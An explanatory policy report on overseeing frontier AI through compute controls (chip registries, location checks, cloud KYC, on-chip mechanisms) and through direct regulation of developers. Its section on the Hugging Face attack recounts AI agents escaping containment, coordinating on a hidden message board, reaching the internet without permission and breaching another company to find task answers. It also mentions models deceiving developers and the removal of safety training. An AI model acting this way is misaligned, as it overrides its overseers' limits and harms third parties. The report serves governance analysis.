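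OpenAI and Anthropic are among the biggest users of AI compute but own very little of what they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million and Anthropic 1.2 million, though the ranges for OpenAI and DeepMind overlap heavily. Anthropic rents capacity from SpaceXAI, a direct competitor, and Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of the older Colossus 1 site.

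Most of the owners' chips do not necessarily serve frontier developers, either. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that Google and Meta use many of theirs to choose advertisements and recommend content. Even a frontier developer may use only a small part of its compute for final training runs. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research instead. Because ownership is concentrated, officials can identify which companies to ask about chip use, but they cannot tell from ownership alone how the chips are used.

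The supply of chips is still concentrated, but Google and Amazon now fill many of their data centers with chips of their own design, so a government can't rely on Nvidia's order book alone. China is also building a supply chain that American rules don't reach, though its leading chip designer, Huawei, remains far behind. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei's output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's even if it smuggled in ten times its entire domestic supply in 2028 of usable high-bandwidth memory, a scarce component of AI chips. A Council on Foreign Relations article that argues for keeping export controls describes a similar gap.

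Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts. That is about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, two and a half times the figure for Colossus 2. Less efficient chips give a Chinese cluster a larger physical footprint for the same capacity, which makes it easier to spot from above. However, the US government has no power to inspect the site or shut it down, and Epoch AI's ownership figures exclude any export-controlled chips smuggled into China. The United States and its allies still have a great deal of leverage over most of the world's AI chips through the supply chain, but covering the rest would take an agreement with China.

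### Three uses of compute oversight

Sastry and colleagues describe three capacities that compute could give a government: visibility, allocation and enforcement.

Visibility means knowing who is developing and using advanced AI. An international chip registry is one policy that would provide it. Manufacturers, sellers and resellers would report each transfer of a cutting-edge AI chip, and auditors could compare these records with the chips that owners actually hold. If a company had taken delivery of 20,000 chips but could show auditors only 12,000, the auditors would know to investigate the missing 8,000. A registry would also help with forecasting, because a country that is accumulating chips today may be able to train a much more capable model next year.

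Allocation means influencing who gets compute and for what purpose. Some of this is uncontroversial, such as the public programs in the United States and Britain that give researchers access to computing power they couldn't otherwise afford. Governments could direct more of that capacity to defensive work, like finding and fixing software vulnerabilities, so that protections are in place before attacks occur.

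A much more ambitious form of allocation would be a "compute reserve", in which one or more governments would buy most of the leading AI chips at market prices and release them at a chosen pace. In the paper's example, if the reserve concluded that AI was advancing too quickly for society to adapt, it would fill only half of each order from the previous six months and keep the remaining chips for at least six more. Manufacturers would still be paid for everything they made, so they would have more incentive to build factories than under a production cap. But taxpayers would bear the loss as newer chips made the stored ones less valuable, and officials would gain a kind of power over an entire technology that societies rarely give anyone.

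Enforcement means preventing or responding to violations. For example, the law could make access to large amounts of cloud compute conditional on good conduct. A developer planning a large deployment would have to submit audit results before the cloud company supplied the chips, and the company could withdraw them if it detected a violation. Because cloud companies profit from approving customers, Sastry and colleagues would have regulators set the conditions and the companies apply them. Conditional access is more precise than an export ban, which denies chips to harmless users as well as dangerous ones.

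All three involve acting before anyone has been harmed, whereas governments often prefer to fine or tax people for damage afterward. The argument for acting early is that some harms would be too large for any company to compensate for. A model that helped one user design a new pathogen could endanger people everywhere, even if few people had access to it. Sastry and colleagues would reserve compute controls for such risks. This limit matters to their case because the same controls look excessive as a response to biased hiring software or bad medical advice.

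### What escapes

Compute oversight works best when the danger comes from a few general-purpose models that need enormous amounts of compute. Some dangerous models may be specialized and need far less. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, outperformed people at its task after training on fewer than 10^23 operations, about a hundredth of the compute behind models like GPT-4. It is not a weapon, but a similarly small model could help design one. The 2023 order tried to account for such models by setting a threshold of 10^23 operations for those trained mainly on biological sequence data. Lowering a threshold that far subjects many more developers to the rules, including academic groups with no dangerous intentions.

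People can also alter a large model cheaply after someone else has trained it. Meta published the weights of its Llama 2 Chat model after considerable safety testing. Researchers then removed the safety features for $200, and the altered model answered most requests for harmful information. They used a single GPU, so a registry of large clusters would not have recorded their work.

Sastry and colleagues accept that compute oversight can't cover cases like these and that governments will need other policies for them. Compute is one input among several and an imperfect guide to what a model can do. They would exempt small-scale and consumer hardware, partly to limit the threat to privacy and the concentration of power in government. In 2022, AI chips for data centers made up less than 1% of high-end chips and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips, so most computing would be unaffected. The distinction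 between data center and consumer chips could become less clear if developers learned to train large models on linked gaming chips.

Better algorithms and cheaper hardware also reduce the cost of reaching a given level of capability, so a model that needs a monitored cluster today may eventually run on equipment that nobody monitors. For this reason, Sastry and colleagues think compute controls may mostly affect when a capability spreads and who gets it first. They want governments to use the delay to build defenses, relying heavily on the large clusters they can still oversee. The value of the delay depends on whether anyone builds those defenses in time, which a chip registry can't ensure.

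## How governments could monitor and control compute clusters

Proposals for overseeing compute range from having data center owners fill in a form to making chips that won't run without a license. Most would give officials information and leave any action to other laws. Many also rely on cloud companies, which already track how many hours each customer uses their chips.

### Registers of data centers and chips

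The simplest register would list large clusters. The 2023 executive order required American owners to report each one's location and computing power to the federal government, as Heim, Fist and colleagues explain in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024). Such a list shows officials which companies could host a large training run, but not who is using the machines or for what purpose. Heim and colleagues expected the order's high threshold to miss some clusters capable of training a leading model.

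For more detail, governments could keep a register of individual chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces export controls, record the serial number and owner of each controlled chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a version that would track each chip from manufacture to destruction.

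BIS already has part of this information. Exporters tell it how many chips they ship and to whom, but those filings record past shipments and don't show what is in a building today. Foreign data centers with a pre-approved status must also keep inventory logs and report to BIS twice a year. A full register would extend a similar duty to everyone else.

Resale is the main difficulty for the register. Nvidia sells some chips directly to users and others through server builders such as Dell or through distributors, which sell to many small resellers around the world. American law still applies to a foreign reseller, but BIS may need help from that company's government to see its records. Grunewald said in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that smugglers usually buy chips legally in a third country and re-export them. The register would therefore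 be least reliable for the sales that matter most to export enforcement.

### Checking where the chips are

Officials need a way to check whether the register is accurate. Avellar and Grunewald compare several methods that they think BIS or outside auditors could introduce within about a year.

| Check | Maturity | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace a sample of chips through export documents | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |
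| Time a chip's replies to servers in known places | Novel | High | Not invasive |
| Direct staff around the building by live video | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Ask the owner to send in randomly chosen chips | Novel | High | Relatively invasive |
| Visit the site and check serial numbers | Established | High | Invasive |

The ratings are Avellar and Grunewald's own judgments, not test results.

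Inspectors can detect large numbers of missing chips by checking a small random sample. If 2,000 of the 20,000 chips registered at a site are missing, a random check of 20 has about a 12% chance (0.9^20) of finding none missing, and a check of 44 has about a 1% chance. The owner must not know in advance which chips the inspectors will choose, and the inspectors must be able to recognize a genuine chip. In a 2026 indictment, American prosecutors alleged that three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro had arranged for inspectors to see dummy servers in place of machines that had gone to China. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to confirm that the equipment works.

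Having owners return chips for inspection would save inspectors the journey. The owner would have perhaps 24 to 48 hours to deliver the chosen chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate. This would probably cause little disruption, because data centers routinely replace broken chips. In one study of 1,056 GPUs, the operator replaced about 0.45% of them a year, which would be 90 chips a year in a cluster of 20,000. Embassies would need secure storage and trained staff, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few countries where the risk of smuggling is high.

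Governments could check a chip's location without visiting it by timing its replies to a server. Many recent AI chips contain a secret cryptographic key that can prove their identity. A trusted "landmark" server sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs a reply with its key, and the server measures how long the exchange took. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If a chip supposedly in Malaysia answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, the signal has traveled at most 1,500 kilometers there and back. The chip must therefore be within 750 kilometers of the server, which rules out mainland China.

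A slow reply is much weaker evidence of a chip's location than a fast one. A chip that takes 40 milliseconds to answer may be in China, or in Malaysia on a poor connection. Officials would have a reason to investigate, but not proof of smuggling. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes ways of combining measurements from several servers to estimate the most likely location, though turning delays into distances remains a technical problem.

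In *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Brass and Aarne estimated that a software version of location verification would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Avellar and Grunewald's estimate is higher, including up to $12.5 million a year for the landmark servers. Even that is small compared with the $240 million it might cost to rent 20,000 chips for three months.

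Estimates of readiness differ too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated that timing checks would be ready in two to four years. Developers have already demonstrated a rudimentary version on Nvidia's H100 chips, and Nvidia has since built its own, Fleet Intelligence, which it presented in December 2025. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* described it as optional software that estimates a chip's location from delays in communicating with Nvidia's servers.

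On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require some AI-focused cloud companies outside the United States to use its chip-tracking tool, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Export officials could then audit the chips' location and authenticity, as The Korea Times reported in *Nvidia adds AI chip tracking, security chiefs ahead of Huang's hearings* (2026). The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, far fewer than OpenAI alone uses.

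Fleet Intelligence also depends on the customer's cooperation. It sends no data directly to Nvidia and can't identify smuggled chips by itself, according to a TechCrunch report cited in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance*. On the day of Nvidia's announcement, the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte said it had shipped the servers reportedly found in Shanghai to a customer in Malaysia. A smuggler has no reason to install reporting software voluntarily, so the tool is more useful for confirming that honest customers still have their chips. If reporting were compulsory, inspectors would have a reason to visit when a chip stopped reporting.

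Timing checks don't work while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, because chips can respond only once they are installed and connected. An owner who controls the network, or an intruder who takes over a landmark server, could also distort the measurements. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge this, so their "high" rating, defined as difficult to evade even for state-backed groups, looks generous. They would use timing as a first alarm, then follow up with video or a visit.

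Location data doesn't give a government control over the chips. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders have agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defense bill. The Act would require location checks on exported chips, but it would not let officials disable a diverted chip. They could refuse the buyer further exports or open a criminal case, but the chip would keep working.

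All these checks also start from what owners have declared. In the 1980s, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency concentrated on declared nuclear sites and failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons program. The agency later began to consider a wider range of information about each country. Officials checking a chip register would need other sources, such as data on power use and satellite images, to find undeclared clusters.

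### Reports of training runs

A developer could report large training runs directly to the government, as the 2023 order required of American companies. Those companies also had to describe how they protected their models' weights. When a foreign developer rented American compute, the cloud company had to report the run.

Officials learn from such reports which companies are about to train the largest models and what precautions those companies say they are taking. The government could then ask questions, offer to test the model or warn the agencies that would have to deal with a new capability. But it would not see the training itself, and the order did not explain how to check that a report was complete.

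Heim and colleagues see a role for cloud companies in this monitoring. A regulator could compare a developer's report with its cloud provider's bill, much as a tax office can compare an employee's return with the employer's payroll. If the developer had reported nothing but the provider had billed it for 100 million chip-hours, officials would have reason to question the developer. The provider could keep the billing records itself and report to the government only when it had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation.

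### A customer who wants 20,000 chips

Banks must verify who their customers are and report suspicious activity. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes similar Know-Your-Customer (KYC) duties for companies that rent out large amounts of compute. The duties would begin at a threshold measured in FLOP, initially set at the level of leading models at the time, such as GPT-4, and reviewed regularly. It is an open question whether a FLOP threshold still identifies dangerous models.

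Suppose an AI company wants to rent the cluster from the earlier training example, 20,000 H100 chips for 90 days, and the threshold is 2 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly the estimated training compute of GPT-4. At the same 40% utilization, each chip-hour billed provides about 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP, so the whole order provides about 6.2 × 10^25. That is about three times the threshold, so the provider must begin its checks before signing the contract. The provider will probably know about the order well in advance, since one this large takes months of capacity planning and negotiation with its sales team.

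The provider asks for proof of incorporation, the company's registered address, its tax number and the names of its directors. It also asks who really owns the company, including anyone with a stake of at least 25%. Each owner must supply a date of birth, nationality, home address and government identity number. The provider checks the answers against official registries. Most companies have already given their bank this information, so the process requires no new technology.

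The customer then states in general terms what it wants the chips for, and whether it will rent any to others. Providers can easily collect such statements but often can't confirm them.

Next, the provider compares the customer with risk profiles that the government has written. Warning signs include a name on a sanctions list, unclear funding, strong ties to a country of concern, and a request for far more compute than leading models normally need. If the customer matches a profile, the provider reports the customer to a new unit in the Commerce Department. If not, the provider keeps the file and the rental goes ahead.

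The government might therefore learn nothing at this stage about an ordinary American start-up with known investors. Under Egan and Heim's scheme, officials receive reports on high-risk customers and can consult records later, but they don't get a running list of every large training project. A government that wants such a list would have to add a separate reporting requirement.

Once the chips are running, the provider tracks the total compute used. The cluster uses 480,000 chip-hours a day, or about 6.9 × 10^23 FLOP. If the company had instead rented the chips week by week, without saying how long it would need them, Egan and Heim propose that the provider issue warnings at levels such as 50% and 80% of the threshold, which the company would reach on days 15 and 24. The company would cross the threshold on day 29, and the provider would end its access if it hadn't completed the identity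 checks by then.

The dates depend on how the provider counts compute. If it assumed that the chips always ran at full speed, the company would reach the threshold on day 12. This assumption is safer for a regulator, but it would bring more small customers into the scheme.

During the rental, the provider also looks for changes that don't fit the stated purpose. If the company said it was running a chatbot but its use of the cluster resembles training, the provider asks for an explanation and may reassess the risk. If the company has broken the rules, the government could order the provider to pause or end the service. Egan and Heim consider this the main advantage over export controls. A government can't easily recall a chip after letting a company ship it abroad, but a cloud provider can cut off a remote user at any time.

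They would also require providers to have a license to supply above-threshold compute to organizations on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of restricted foreign buyers. They opposed a blanket ban on Chinese customers, which they thought would push those customers toward Chinese or other foreign suppliers and leave the United States knowing less about them. CBS News reports that Nvidia is implementing new Commerce Department rules on remote access to chips.

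The running total covers all the compute the customer uses, including experiments and every model it trains. Egan and Heim note that total use may be two to four times what the final training run takes. At that ratio, the final run in the example would use between 1.6 × 10^25 and 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so the company could go well past the threshold without training any single model that exceeds it.

Banking also gives reasons for caution. US regulators did not enforce reporting under the Bank Secrecy Act from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985. Complying with financial crime rules cost American institutions an estimated $40.7 billion in 2022. A compute scheme should cost much less because so few customers rent on this scale, but it would still need a regulator willing to punish providers that approve everyone.

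### What a cloud provider can see

Heim and colleagues describe four roles for cloud providers: securing AI systems, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and enforcing rules. Providers already perform parts of all four for commercial reasons, though not equally well.

Providers guard their buildings, update their machines and keep customers' work separate. Heim and colleagues judge these security measures good enough against opportunistic attackers if customers also take precautions, but almost certainly inadequate against well-funded state hackers. A government could set higher security standards for any provider that hosts leading models.

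Record-keeping is much easier. Providers store names, payment details and internet addresses, along with the type and number of chips each customer used and for how long. A regulator could ask for these records after an accident to find out who trained the model responsible.

Providers can measure a cluster's power consumption and how much data moves between its machines or out to the internet. Some also record how heavily each chip's processor and memory are used. None of this requires access to the customer's code, training data or model, which providers normally cannot inspect.

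A provider can estimate how much compute a customer has used from the bill, as in the example above. This gives an upper limit on the compute used for any one job, because the bill doesn't show how the customer divided the total between jobs. A more precise method uses measurements from the chips, such as counts of the instructions they have executed. Heim and colleagues consider both methods feasible.

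If the government decided to limit how much compute foreign cloud companies could sell to certain customers, Avellar and Grunewald would have the companies that buy American chips submit such totals to BIS or an auditor twice a year. They call this audit novel and moderately effective. The reports would be too infrequent to prevent violations, because a 90-day training run could begin and end between two of them.

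Telling training from inference is harder than measuring total compute use. Both keep large numbers of the same chips busy with the same kinds of arithmetic, so the bill may look identical, and the provider has to work out the purpose from the pattern of use. In early 2024, Heim and colleagues expected a large training run to use tens of thousands of chips at a fairly steady rate. The machines would exchange data with each other in regular patterns and communicate little with the outside world. A chatbot service, by contrast, has to receive questions and send back answers all day.

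These patterns change as developers find new methods. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model produces many answers and learns from their scores, so a training run can include a lot of inference. A provider that relied on patterns from 2024 might misread such a run. Some customers may also try to disguise their work.

Researchers have tested automatic classification with some success. One group used a public dataset of more than 3,000 jobs run on AI chips and identified, with 95% accuracy, which of ten types of model each job involved. Others reached similar accuracy on different computing tasks, in some cases from power consumption alone. But researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, on a small range of hardware, and nobody was trying to deceive them. Identifying the type of model also differs from determining whether a customer is training a frontier model or serving one.

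Even a classifier that is 95% accurate might raise too many false alarms. Suppose a provider classifies 1,000 large jobs, ten of which are frontier training runs. If it misclassifies 5% of each kind, it would flag nine or ten of the real runs and about 50 other jobs, so roughly five in six alarms would be false. Heim and colleagues therefore suggest that providers first ask customers what they are doing, use the classifier to check the answer, and follow up on doubtful cases. A system like this could help officials decide which customers to question, but not which ones to shut down.

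Enforcement is simple when it applies to a whole account. Providers already suspend customers who don't pay or who break their terms of service, and they can do the same on a regulator's instructions. They cannot currently block one model while leaving the customer's other work alone unless they can inspect the code or data. A suspension could therefore interrupt harmless services along with the dangerous training run, which is a reason for any law authorizing suspensions to include a quick appeal.

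A provider can see only the work done on its own machines, so a customer could stay below the threshold at each provider by dividing its work among several. Providers could compare records to catch this, possibly with cryptographic methods that reveal only the customers they have in common. Competitors that share customer information risk breaking antitrust law, so Egan and Heim want official guidance on what is allowed. Heim and colleagues add that providers should record how fast a customer uses compute as well as the total, because a customer with an unusually powerful cluster may deserve attention before its total is high.

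KYC rules are also much weaker when the provider and the developer are the same company. Google trains models in its own data centers, so no independent seller vets it. Egan and Heim would consider extending the scheme to in-house clusters, but the company would then be reporting on itself. Heim and colleagues suggest outside scrutiny, rewards for whistleblowers and perhaps licenses for the providers. These measures are more intrusive than identity checks and would apply to some of the largest frontier developers.

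American rules would not cover foreign-owned clusters outside US jurisdiction, and customers might move to them to avoid strict rules. Foreign customers already have reasons to worry about American access to their data. In 2022, the US government used its foreign intelligence powers to order Microsoft to hand over data from at least 42,000 accounts. Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider might report a customer in an allied country to that country's government, which could share some of the information with the United States.

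### Inspecting the training run itself

To enforce some rules, regulators would need to know what happened during training. A law might forbid training on certain data, require a safety test at a particular stage, or limit the size of a single run. Regulators couldn't tell from chip-hours whether a developer had complied with such a law.

In his 2023 paper *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check such rules without watching every chip continuously. Software built into each AI chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights held in the chip's memory for inspectors to retrieve later. The developer would keep records of the training run that produced those weights, including its data and settings. Inspectors would retrieve the snapshots from a sample of chips and ask the developer to show which training run each came from.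 They could test the answer by repeating short stretches of the training and comparing the results.

A large run uses many chips, so inspectors would have a good chance of finding it by examining only a few of them. A snapshot that the developer couldn't explain would be evidence of an undeclared run. Shavit's system also depends on a chip register, since inspectors can't sample chips they don't know about. The system would not cover consumer devices.

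Proving facts about a training run without revealing trade secrets remains an unsolved problem. In 2023, Choi and colleagues proposed a way to verify training data, but it required the developer to share sensitive information with the inspector. In 2024, Heim and colleagues concluded that no provider could verify such details without seeing the customer's code or data.

Heim and colleagues see more promise in "confidential computing", which uses a protected area inside a chip to keep code and data hidden even from the machine's owner. The protected area can also produce a signed record of the work it has done, which a developer could use to show that it had run a required safety test without revealing the model. Nvidia's H100 and several server processors already have such protected areas. When Heim and colleagues wrote, developers had not fully tested them for this purpose in commercial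 data centers, and checks on training were less advanced than checks on finished models.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) finds that security features on chips could give inspectors checking a country's compliance with an AI agreement the clearest view of how owners use the chips, but it also finds severe security problems. The inspected country would have the chips in its own buildings, and the inspecting country might not trust the companies that made them. Owners might have to replace insecure chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* similarly judges that the H100's protection against someone reinstalling older, weaker software is probably inadequate for verification.

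### Rules built into chips

Chips could also enforce rules themselves. Some researchers propose a design called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, which adds a secure processor that could measure how much computation a chip performs, confirm its location and apply conditions on its use. If it worked reliably, governments might not need to know where chips were, since the same limits would apply everywhere.

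Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the Chip Security Act, plans to propose a licensing system for advanced chips next year. Owners would need a license to operate the chips, and each chip would have to verify its license before going online, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), which cites MIT Technology Review. Officials could then act against chips in a company's own building, which they can't do through a cloud provider.

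The current Chip Security Act stops well short of this. According to *The Chip Security Act*, a defense of the bill by the advocacy group CAIS Action Fund, the bill says that nothing in it requires a kill switch or a mechanism that disables chips outside an approved area. The industry has still resisted it. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's requirements untested and potentially unworkable. Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, but Nvidia has not confirmed this, and Foster says the company put nothing in writing.

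Besides adding cost, a remote off switch could have a flaw that lets an attacker disable chips in legitimate use, such as a hospital's. Foreign buyers may also not want to run important services on hardware that the US government can turn off. China's internet regulator has already questioned Nvidia about whether location features could serve as a backdoor, which the company denies.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* classes software location checks as feasible in the near term but says that versions built into hardware with strong protection against tampering still need research. Manufacturers would mostly add such functions to new chips, so the millions already in data centers would keep running without them. To stop a training run on those existing chips, a government would have to order the cloud provider to do it, or the developer if the developer owned the cluster.

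## The case for regulating developers and their models directly

A rival intermediate goal focuses mainly on developers rather than their hardware, so a government could pursue it without knowing where the chips are. Supporters want governments to make frontier developers, however much compute they use, test their models for dangerous abilities, guard the models against theft, disclose the test results and let outsiders check them.

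### Why start with the company

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan 2025) argues that legal duties should attach to the firm rather than to models that cross a technical threshold or to particular uses of AI. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan wrote the paper before Ball joined the White House science office. They estimate that five to ten American firms are at the frontier.

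Ball and Ramakrishnan compare drug regulation with bank regulation, and think AI developers are more like banks. Regulators approve drugs one by one, because a drug takes years to develop and rarely becomes riskier after it leaves the factory. They supervise a bank as a whole, because its products change all the time and a failure in its internal processes can suddenly make a safe product dangerous.

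Some dangers have little to do with any one model. A foreign spy might steal a powerful training method from a developer, or an employee might sabotage the developer's safety systems. A developer might also have one model that is good at carrying out long tasks and a weaker one that knows a lot about pathogens. Each might pass a safety review on its own even if the two could be dangerous together.

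Rules that apply only at release come too late to address some risks. A model could learn to deceive its developer during training, and the developer could then use it to write code, watch for intruders or help build the next model before releasing it.

Supporters also prefer to measure dangerous abilities directly, for example by testing whether a model can break into a computer network. Training compute is an input, and experts dispute how well it predicts what a model can do. But Ball and Ramakrishnan would not let test results decide which companies the law covers, because companies would then have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities.

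They suggest a spending test instead. In their sample wording, the law would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Legislators can follow changes in spending more easily than changes in training methods. The law also wouldn't need to define a "new model", which is difficult when developers constantly adjust and combine old ones. A covered company would regularly report any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in anything it was training, storing or deploying.

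A company might try to avoid a spending test by dividing its research budget among subsidiaries. Courts and bank regulators already have ways of treating related companies as one, and with so few firms involved, the split would be easy to spot. Ball and Ramakrishnan are less confident that the test would work if models well behind the frontier could help someone make a biological weapon. It would then miss many of the relevant developers, and the two admit they have no very good answer.

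### From disclosure to a license

Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open how strict the rules should be. The mildest version is disclosure, in which a company publishes how it manages risks and reports serious incidents to officials. A stricter law would require an outside audit. The auditor might check only that the company follows its own policy, or might judge the policy against an external standard, which is much harder to meet. Unlike auditors, evaluators examine what the model can do and how it behaves.

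A developer has to do more to produce a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate in a particular setting. Some countries require one from the operators of nuclear plants or offshore oil platforms. An AI developer that wanted to test a model's hacking skills might argue that the model could not reach the internet, and would have to show why. If the evidence later proved wrong, the company would no longer have a valid case for running the test. The method depends on a reviewer who knows enough to find weak steps in the argument.

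Licensing is the strictest option. Ball and Ramakrishnan place nuclear regulation at the strictest end of the range, but do not endorse it for AI. It requires an operating license for each site, continuous inspection and security clearances for staff.

The United States may already have an informal version of licensing. In June 2026 the president ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before release, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, claims that the administration regularly prevents releases on unspecified criteria. If that is right, developers would at least know what they had to prove under a formal licensing system, and they could appeal.

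It is unclear who would run such a system. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considers existing government institutions poorly equipped to evaluate frontier risks and points to FINRA, the securities industry's self-regulatory body, as one example to learn from. The executive branch is considering a similar organization for AI, according to an article in Lawfare. Its rules would legally bind every frontier developer, and developers could appeal to a supervising agency and then to a federal court. Critics expect it either to fall under the industry's control or to stifle the industry. Ball has separately proposed government-licensed private standards bodies, a plan that *Liability for Misuse of Models* describes as a marketplace of such organizations.

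### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's models escaped the isolated computers meant to contain them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to a research model that the company never intended to release. Many copies of the model were working as agents, acting on their own to complete assigned tasks, and they looked elsewhere for the answers to those tasks. They shared discoveries on an improvised message board. Of the tasks they discussed there during the incident, 93% came from a set of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

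The events leading to the attack began on 12 May, when an agent left the first message on a message board during training. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents using the board and reaching the internet without permission. On 5 July, after heavy agent activity had knocked out an internal service, OpenAI opened a security incident, but the people who led the response did not understand the significance of what the team had seen in May. OpenAI repaired the service and resumed its hacking tests. By 8 July the agents had a new message board and internet access again, and over the next few days they broke into Hugging Face.

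OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion. OpenAI connected the alarm to the intrusion the next day. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), the company discovered it was responsible when it contacted Hugging Face to have credentials revoked. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) concludes from OpenAI's technical report that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

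Compute oversight would probably have revealed very little of this. A chip register would have confirmed that OpenAI had many chips, and a provider's identity checks would have confirmed that the customer was OpenAI. If the research model's training had passed a reporting threshold, officials would have known that the model existed, but a total FLOP figure would not have shown them that agents were leaving each other messages. A cloud provider can measure how much data a customer sends to the internet, but it would not have known which machines OpenAI meant to keep offline.

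Officials with the power to shut down a cluster could have prevented the attack if they had known in early July what one OpenAI team had seen in May. They could have learned it from an incident report, a whistleblower or an evaluator inside the company. A regulator focused on developers would have been more likely to find this information than one focused on compute.

The attack also suggests that a law requiring more tests without setting rules for containment could cause more incidents like this one. OpenAI was testing the model, as supporters of direct regulation want developers to do, and had reduced its safeguards to see what it was capable of. A safety case might have helped, because the observations in May contradicted any claim that the agents could not get online, but someone would still have had to pass those observations to the person responsible for the safety case.

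The outside investigation was also limited in scope. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organizations, published a 91-page analysis in August. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the team's observations in May, the response on 5 July and the alarm on 19 July. A company that invites evaluators can decide how much of its own conduct they examine, unless a law or contract prevents it.

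### What Illinois, California and the White House adopted

Illinois has gone furthest among the states. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. From January 2028 they must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and hire an independent auditor every year. California and New York have similar laws that do not require the audit, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, treats the audit as part of a broader shift from self-reported compliance to independent verification.

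The auditor can see unredacted documents, and the auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other. However, *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that the auditor checks whether a company follows its own standards. A company with a weak framework could pass easily. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that no law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate, and that each of the three leading developers has walked back or worked around its own commitments in the past two years. The fines are also small. A first violation costs up to $1 million, or 0.2% of the minimum revenue for a "large" developer.

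SB 315 might not have brought the Hugging Face attack to light any sooner, even if all its duties had been in force. An earlier, engrossed version of the bill, Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, ties transparency reports to the release of a model, and OpenAI never planned to release this one. That version also requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, but most categories of qualifying incident involve death, injury or a catastrophe. Another category covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and OpenAI could have disputed whether the attack met that condition. The 72 hours also begin only when the developer has good reason to believe an incident has occurred, which for the Hugging Face intrusion was probably 20 July.

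The most relevant duty in that version is a summary of risks from the internal use of models, which large developers would normally send to the state every three months. About two months passed between the first message and the attack, so all of it could have fallen between two summaries. Compute records would have helped Illinois with the narrower question of whether the research model had passed 10^26 operations and was therefore a "frontier model" under the law.

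Two California laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September, SB 813 and AB 1405, regulate AI auditors but do not oblige developers to hire them. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said that no company should "grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. From 2029, AB 1405 requires anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law to register. Auditors may not review their own earlier work, or assign someone who was responsible for the same matter at the client within the past 12 months. SB 813 adds a voluntary tier of "independent verification organizations" with state credentials. Developers have some incentive to use auditors because an audit can reduce their legal liability, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

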